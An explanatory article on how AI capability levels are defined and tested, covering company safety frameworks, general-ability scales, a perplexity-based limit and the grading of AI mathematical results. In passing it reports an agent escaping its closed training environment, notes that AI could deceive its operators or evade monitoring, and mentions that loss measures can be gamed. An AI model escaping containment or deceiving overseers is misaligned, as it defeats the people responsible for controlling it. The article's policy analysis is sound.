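# AI capability levels: how they are defined, tested and used to anticipate misuse and set safeguards

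## What capability levels are and what they are for

AI capability levels describe what an AI system can do, ranked from less to more able. Developers and governments use them to track progress in AI and to decide in advance what protections a dangerous ability will require. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the top level of cyberattack ability in its framework, first published in December 2023. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and in September it released the model with the stronger protections outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026).

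The line between two levels is a capability threshold. When a model crosses it, the developer is supposed to respond in a way it specified beforehand, usually by strengthening safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability: a limit on what users can get from the model, monitoring of what they do with it, or protection against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission.

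### Four things called levels

People in this field use the word "level" for at least four different things, which causes much confusion. A capability level describes what a system can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. An autonomy level describes how much people leave it to do alone. A harm level, which many companies call a risk level, describes how much damage the system could cause in actual use. A safeguard level describes how strong the protections around it are.

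Suppose a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, but its developer keeps it on an isolated computer where a dozen vetted biologists question it and check every answer. The model has very high capability, strong safeguards, almost no autonomy and low expected harm. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model's capability stays the same, and it still acts only when asked. But Karnofsky (2024) points out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Publishing them therefore removes most of the safeguards and sharply increases the expected harm.

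Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this dependence into arithmetic. For each route to an attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

AI's contribution is that figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all the routes. They then multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public online interface, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for published weights. The values in the cyberattack version are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The structure still shows why a capability level cannot stand in for a harm level, because the exposure factor can change while capability stays the same.

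Published frameworks mix these meanings, which affects whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI defines its cyberattack thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind in 2025 defined its own by how much additional harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, without reaching Google DeepMind's. This could happen without either company making a mistake.

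Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) is a useful example of keeping the scales separate. It has one set of levels for capability, another from 0 to 4 for the security of the weights, and a third from 0 to 3 for safeguards on deployment. The name of one capability level, "Autonomy level 1", can still confuse readers. It describes a model that is *able* to acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware, whether or not anyone allows it to.

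### From a threat model to a safeguard

Most frameworks that use capability thresholds rest on what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay deployment or development. His worked example, on chemical and biological weapons, shows how much is involved in carrying out such a commitment.

The reasoning starts from a threat model, a specific account of who could use a model to cause what harm, and by what steps. Karnofsky argues that few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. A model that could advise as well as an expert would remove that limit for anyone with access to it. A threat model can fail at any step. Karnofsky acknowledges that tight enough controls on materials, including DNA synthesis, might prevent even a well-advised attacker from producing anything.

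The developer derives a threshold from the threat model by asking what a model would need to be able to do, at minimum, for the scenario to happen. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, this way, as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause the harm. Plainly worded thresholds usually leave several numerical choices unstated. Karnofsky, for example, sets his at a "substantial chance" of success for a malicious person with no deep expertise. His notes suggest this might mean a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

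Most misuse thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. Measured uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that OpenAI measures uplift for biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Some companies also weigh what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A developer that measures risk this way will find less of it in the same model, and less each year as its rivals' models improve.

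The ideal test would give ordinary people a laboratory and the model, give a control group the laboratory alone, and see which group produced a working weapon. Nobody can run that test, so testers substitute harmless organisms for dangerous ones or, most often, ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to replace an expert, but doing well doesn't show that it could.

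So somebody has to make a judgement, and the usual finding is that developers can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that several developers reported something of this kind in 2025 and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. He proposes a buffer, so that the "then" part of an if-then commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

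Safeguards must also be based on the threat model. In the weapons example, a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice out of the deployed model, and a terrorist group must be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it. This last condition makes the scheme binding, but it is also the hardest for a company to honour.

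### Why conditions, and not a ban or a size limit

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and some people favoured requiring licences for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued instead for a conditional rule that stops development where tests find danger and lets it continue where they do not. People who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept this rule, because they do not have to agree on when the tests will find danger. The approach depends heavily on METR's proviso that the tests be accurate enough.

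The argument against a size limit is that size is only a proxy for capability. Two models trained with equal computation can differ greatly in how well they answer virology questions, and better training methods let a small new model match a large old one. A limit on computation will therefore burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Its advantage over a capability threshold is that a regulator can know the figure before training begins, and there is little to argue about afterwards. A capability test can be run only once the model exists, and its result depends on how hard the tester tried.

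Developers had their own reasons for adopting capability levels. A company can use a written threshold to plan which protections to build and roughly by when. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to speed up hiring to be ready for its next level. Conditional promises probably also appealed to companies because they require little of them until the condition is met, and each company set its own thresholds. Karnofsky has a stake in the subject, since he helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

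The approach has limits that its proponents stated early. Karnofsky thinks it a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents rather than a single catastrophe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and a month after publishing its page it amended the text to say that they were not meant to replace regulation. It also foresaw that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore proposed a clause allowing a developer to continue in that situation if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic cited much the same problem in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

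### Borrowed scales and first policies

The idea of capability levels draws on two older scales, which grade safeguards and autonomy rather than capability. Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, from an ordinary teaching bench to the sealed suites where staff study Ebola virus. The level describes the containment, and biologists sort the organisms separately into risk groups. The levels of driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International numbers from 0 to 5, describe how a car and its driver divide the work. Two cars that steer equally well can be at different levels if only one of them needs its driver to keep watching the road. Researchers at Google DeepMind used the driving scale as their precedent when they proposed levels of general AI ability in 2023, hoping for a similar common vocabulary.

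Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety scale. Biologists distinguish between a danger and the protection against it, but Anthropic at first used the term for both, writing of the need for "ASL-3 safety measures by the time we have ASL-3 models". Since October 2024 it has used the term only for the safeguards.

Anthropic put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general account of such policies a week later. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced. The companies promised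 to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, to describe how they would keep risk below them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Each company could set its own thresholds.

### What the published policies share

Four more companies joined later, making twenty. The number of companies with a published framework more than doubled during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and by that December METR counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund gave the same total in March 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's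 *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence gathered up to June 2026, still found no published framework at Z.ai and found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements. One element is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do.

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
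|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outside parties | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |

The companies' policies are more alike in the threats they cover than in the procedures they set out. The most common threats are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Every company promises deployment safeguards, but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds in METR's sense, so it is unclear what would trigger theirs. Five of the twelve companies do not commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities in testing, so a model could cross a threshold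 unnoticed. The counts cover only whether a policy includes an element, not how good it is. They also use Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite, so the figures for halting probably now overstate how many companies commit to it.

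## Choosing what a scale of general ability measures

Each threshold in a company policy concerns a particular dangerous ability. Other scales rank AI systems by overall ability, usually as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Anyone who builds such a scale has to decide which tasks count and how to rate a model that is excellent at some of them and poor at others. These decisions can change a model's rating by several levels.

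### Levels of AGI

The fullest scale of this kind comes from Google DeepMind, where Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It need not think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them). Two researchers had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss so many subjects. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth without reliability is not enough.
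3. Count mental tasks and don't require physical ones. The mental tasks should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Go by potential, not deployment. A system that could replace a worker qualifies even if the law keeps it out of the job.
5. Test on tasks that people value in real life, even where other tests are easier to score.
6. Describe the path to AGI in stages, not only its end.

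They then built a grid that sets performance against generality. The examples in it date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) | General systems (a wide range of mental tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
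| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; leading chatbots on tasks such as short essays | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

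The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare its written English with that of literate, fluent adults. To rate as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most mental tasks, though it may do far better on some. The leading chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging AGI overall.

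The label "Emerging AGI" can mislead, because systems at that level are not yet AGI as most people use the word. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions. Their grid also lists the same chatbots as narrow AI, for the tasks they did well, so readers can draw different conclusions from it. For example, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI.

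The paper gives percentiles but no list of tasks to apply them to, and it leaves open what share of the tasks counts as "most". Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people are uneven too, and they hesitate to set a figure such as 90 percent. They want people from many disciplines and organizations to help build the test and keep adding tasks. Until that test exists, a rating on this scale is an informed opinion, even though the percentiles look exact.

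They grade autonomy separately, by how people and AI divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Ability that probably makes it workable | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None | None beyond existing ones |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
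| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI characters, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads; a person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job loss, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
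| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | AI pursuing goals nobody intended, concentration of power |

Greater ability makes a higher level of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a driving examiner will want the candidate to drive even if the car could drive itself.

The table is less useful for predicting when each risk will arrive. It pairs full autonomy with Exceptional AGI, and Morris and colleagues assume that such an agent behaves as intended without constant oversight. Companies have put agents to work without waiting for that level of ability or reliability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

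### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported on a simpler scale that OpenAI had shown its staff. Its five stages are chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which can act on a user's behalf for days; innovators, which can help invent things; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

These descriptions are about a line each. OpenAI's executives came closest to giving a criterion when they said that reasoners would handle basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. There was no comparable standard for how original an innovator's work would have to be. The executives placed the company's models at the first stage and close to the second.

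One objection is that the stages mix ability with role. "Reasoner" and "innovator" describe what a system can work out, whereas "chatbot", "agent" and "organization" describe the job people give it, so systems need not reach the stages in order. A model that answers a single question with a new mathematical proof has invented something without acting on anyone's behalf for days. A developer can also turn a mediocre chatbot into an agent, without improving its reasoning, by connecting it to a web browser and letting it run. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by moving "agent" to the autonomy scale, where it comes last instead of third.

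OpenAI's stages show a general audience what kind of product to expect next, but they are a poor basis for safeguards because a company could delay reaching a stage by not offering the product.

### Comparing AI with human abilities

The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI separately on nine human abilities and gives it no overall level. Seven of the abilities are language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (grouped with metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking) and memory (grouped with knowledge and learning). The other two, handling objects and robotic intelligence, concern physical action. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report behind these indicators, and another 25 reviewed it.

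Each indicator has five levels. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*, describes level 1 as very limited or basic functionality and level 5 as full human capacity. The OECD requires AI systems to perform the abilities described at a level "accurately and consistently" to reach it, so occasional strong results are not enough.

Unlike Levels of AGI, the OECD's scales include physical skill. They also stop at human ability, so a system far better than any person at language would get the same score of 5 as one that only equalled people. The scales suit a government that wants to know which jobs AI might change, and the OECD (2026) has since used them to estimate how exposed different occupations are. They are less useful for tracking systems that already surpass people. The OECD finalized its published ratings in November 2024,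 so they are out of date. They showed AI strongest in language and vision and weaker in social intelligence, creativity and physical tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) also starts from human abilities but adds the results into one score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a catalogue that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on mental tests. The paper tests AI in ten areas, each worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 about 57 percent.

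*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for using well-established tests and for stating exactly whom it compares AI with. It also points out that the theory does not determine how to adapt the tests to machines or weight the results. Researchers make those choices and should disclose them.

Another difficulty, which Morris and colleagues had raised earlier, is that a test which works for people may not measure the same thing in a computer. A large vocabulary is a fair sign of general ability in a person, who has to learn most words from context, but a much weaker sign in a model trained on online dictionaries.

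### One model on two scales

Suppose that Astra, the model that led OpenAI to tighten its security in August 2026, matches the top tenth of skilled adults at everything except storing long-term memories, which it cannot do at all. The audit of AGI definitions found that long-term memory storage was a prominent weakness of the systems tested in 2024 and 2025. Astra's real profile is certainly messier, but this simple one makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

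On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, Astra gets full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth, memory storage, for a total of 90 percent. It is not AGI, because their definition requires parity in every area. The total also depends on how the areas are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30 percent instead of 10, the same model would score 70 percent.

Astra's rating on the Levels of AGI scale depends on which tasks the testers choose. If they choose one task for each of the ten abilities, Astra performs at Expert level on nine of them and probably rates as Expert AGI. If they instead choose ten duties of an office job, six of which depend on remembering what a client wanted last month or learning from past mistakes, Astra might do those six no better than an unskilled newcomer, because it would start each day without what it had learned the day before. It would then be Expert at four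 duties and Emerging at six, which would make it Emerging AGI, the same rating as ChatGPT in 2023.

The rating also depends on the pass mark. If testers required Expert performance on 95 percent of tasks, Astra would lose its Expert rating even on the first list. Testers would also have to decide whether notes the model saves to a file count as memory.

Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the full mix of performance levels with each model. This profile leaves out much less than an overall rating, but it can't trigger a rule until somebody decides which of its entries matter.

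### From stages to a single number

A model can improve a great deal without reaching the next stage. Researchers who want a finer measure often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but these become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so there was little room left to improve.

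The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, the method can work from any subset of benchmarks, so two models need not have taken the same tests.

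The formula gives each model a single ability value, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at vision scores somewhere in between, and the index doesn't show the unevenness. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the companion note *Epoch AI* warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

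Perplexity does without exam questions altogether. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text after the first stage. For a passage of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token),

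where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

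### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. He wrote that AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict text, and that other methods mostly make use of what this learning produces. He also published OpenAI's own figures. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), these figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on parts of its codebase that it had kept out of training.

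Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Eight days later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In Constantin's account, these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

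Perplexity alone also does not show how AI compares with people. Limiting how far AI may exceed human ability would require a way to relate perplexity to human ability, and the proposal does not provide one.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection to using it for a limit is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He illustrated this with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

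| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period, as perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its ability but no maximum.

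He also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argues that a developer could adjust training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

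Kaplan also worries that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with published weights to estimate how fast models would still improve under a cap on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. This suggests a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a cap forced those companies to improve them without lowering perplexity. If the companies responded by working harder on reinforcement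 learning, the slowdown would be smaller.

A simpler problem is that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total of 12 units of surprise (the sum in the formula, with its sign reversed). If one developer's software splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other's into 15, the models' log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing per-token scores directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this. The companies would still need a common test text, since each now uses its own.

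Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan's figures still rule out a limit based on perplexity alone.

### General ability and particular dangers

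When a model scores well above its predecessors on a general scale, its developer has good reason to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities, because the model probably has some new abilities and some of those may be harmful. Broad ability also brings risks of its own. Morris and colleagues expect large-scale job displacement at the Expert AGI level. They think extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the next two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators at many tasks might also be able to deceive them.

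But a general scale cannot show whether a model makes a particular harm possible. A model could cross a company's threshold for biological weapons and still be mediocre at most other things. Morris and colleagues recognize that the order in which a system acquires skills matters, for example if it masters chemical engineering before it has sound ethical judgement. They lean towards including dangerous skills in a general benchmark, but note that malicious developers could train models to do well on a public test.

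A single number is even less useful for predicting particular harms. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. A regulator who learns that a model has reached that range can be fairly sure it is more capable than earlier ones, but someone still has to test whether it can guide a beginner through making a virus.

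## Grading scientific and inventive work

OpenAI's five stages don't specify how original an innovator's work must be. A standard for this has to distinguish tools, research assistants and inventors. A tool carries out a step that a person has specified, a research assistant plans and carries out many steps in pursuit of someone else's idea, and an inventor supplies the idea. The difference matters for safety as well as for credit, because some thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research depend on whether a model can come up with something new.

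One system can play all three roles in the same week, so it is easier to grade a piece of work than a system. Evaluators can then ask how often the system produces work of that grade.

Outsiders can rarely grade this work themselves. The Google DeepMind paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a handful of specialists may be able to judge a given mathematical result, which leaves room for exaggeration. AI companies have a motive to overstate what their systems did. Mathematicians now have one too, because a paper attracts more attention if AI seems to have done much of the work.

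### Questions to ask about a result

Two graders who apply the rules below to the same records should usually reach the same answer. The rule about inspiration and the use of journals to measure importance come from Feng and colleagues. The other rules are one workable choice among several.

| Question | What graders record | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Who first stated it, and who gave it to the system | If a person supplied a list of problems, the person chose |
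| Who had the key idea? | The step that a competent specialist could not have supplied routinely, and who first wrote it down | If AI only inspired a person's idea, the idea is the person's |
| How new is the result? | The earliest publication that contains it, from a dated search by a specialist | An earlier publication rules out novelty, even if the system never saw it |
| How important is it? | The best journal or conference likely to accept it | Use the lower grade until outside specialists have read it |
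| Who checked it, and how? | The checkers' names and employers, and their method | Checking a proof by computer does not show that it answers the intended question |
| How much did people steer? | Human messages after the first that changed the direction of the work | Requests to continue or to write more clearly do not count |
| How often does the system succeed? | Successes divided by all attempts, including abandoned ones | Three runs on one problem are three attempts |
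| Does it work beyond one field? | The fields in which the same system earns the same grade | A system with new tools or training is a different system |

The answers often differ. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, for instance, were studying how many ways particles that repel one another can occupy a network. They gave a hard version of the problem to Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, which has separate components to propose, check and revise solutions. Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas, and Lee and Seo turned it into a rigorous proof, partly by finding simpler arguments of their own. People chose the problem, the AI provided the strategy, and people then did the detailed work that would usually fall to an assistant.

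Correctness, relevance and novelty also come apart. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng and colleagues report that it returned 212 possible solutions, of which mathematicians could definitely mark 200 as right or wrong:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one.
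- 13 answered the intended problem. For nine of these a solution already existed, which Aletheia had either looked up or rediscovered.
- That left four new results, two of which solved only part of a problem.

An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of the rediscovered problems, apparently without its authors realizing it. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They checked Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not copied the rediscovered solutions, but acknowledge it could have absorbed some of them indirectly in training.

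The success rate depends on the denominator. The thirteen relevant solutions are 6.5 percent of the 200 that the mathematicians could mark, but under 2 percent of all 700 problems. The four new results are 0.6 percent of the 700. The score also depends on how many runs are counted. On FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that academic mathematicians had solved but not yet published, one run of Aletheia solved four and another solved five. Because the runs solved partly different problems, the best-of-two score was six.

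Patent law has the oldest working definition of invention. An examiner asks whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In American law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite idea of it in complete, working form. Someone who only sets the goal, or builds the thing to another person's design, does not qualify. Graders can also use the person of ordinary skill to decide which steps are routine, but the standard changes with the tools that person is allowed. If they may use a current AI model, many ideas that were not obvious in 2024 become obvious. Patent law does not test for importance, and it does not recognize a machine as an inventor, even if the machine conceives something by itself. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor.

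### Google DeepMind's levels for mathematics

Feng and colleagues took the levels of driving automation as their precedent, but they grade each result on two scales. One is for autonomy:

- **H, primarily human.** People produced the core mathematics. AI helped in minor ways, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the authors could have written themselves.
- **C, collaboration.** People and AI each contributed something essential.
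- **A, essentially autonomous.** AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people remain responsible for the paper.

The other scale, for significance, ignores how the result came about.

| Level | Standard | Google DeepMind's grades for its own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | Suitable for a mathematics contest or a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős problem 652 (A0) |
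| 1: Minor novelty | New, but not enough for a professional research paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A1) |
| 2: Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal | Eigenweights (A2), Lee and Seo's paper (C2), arithmetic volumes (H2) |
| 3: Major advance | Worthy of the five leading general mathematics journals | None |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | Important to a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

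The paper on eigenweights, constants that arise in a branch of number theory, shows what level A requires. Feng and colleagues document the work with a "human-AI interaction card", a short record of who contributed what. A person asked Aletheia to calculate the constants for three families of cases in turn, and each solution was fully correct. Aletheia used techniques from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who first raised the question. A person wrote the final paper.

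Level A does not require the system to choose the problem. The scheme also leaves out the success rate, so a system that solves one problem in a thousand can earn the same A2 as one that solves most of them. Feng and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that successes are rare.

Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to extremely influential ones, because Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid disputes about the relative worth of human research. They warn the public not to read A2 as a sign that AI has caught up with mathematicians. The top-five rule for level 3 is clearer, since almost all mathematicians agree on which journals are the top five. But peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, so grading a new result means predicting what a journal will decide.

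There is also a conflict of interest, because Google DeepMind graded its own work and Feng, a leader of the project, wrote the eigenweights paper. As a partial remedy, the proposal recommends that for any result at level C or A, authors publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas, so that other mathematicians can dispute the grade.

### Scales for laboratories and AI scientists

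In the experimental sciences, a system must also act on the physical world. The most detailed recent scale is in King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). King's team built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, which King describes as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting results. *Transforming Science Labs into Automated Factories of Discovery*, a paper in *Science Robotics*, covers only the laboratory work and divides it into five levels. The Society of Chemical Industry (SCI) and Healthcare in Europe both summarize these levels. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research software, has a scale for agents that may do no laboratory work.

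| Level | King | *Autonomous Research Agents* | *Science Robotics* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An ordinary tool that does only the calculations or searches people request | Assists a person | No such level |
| 1 | Does one bounded task, such as analysing data | Can search and write code while a person directs | Machines do single tasks, such as handling liquids, and people do most of the work |
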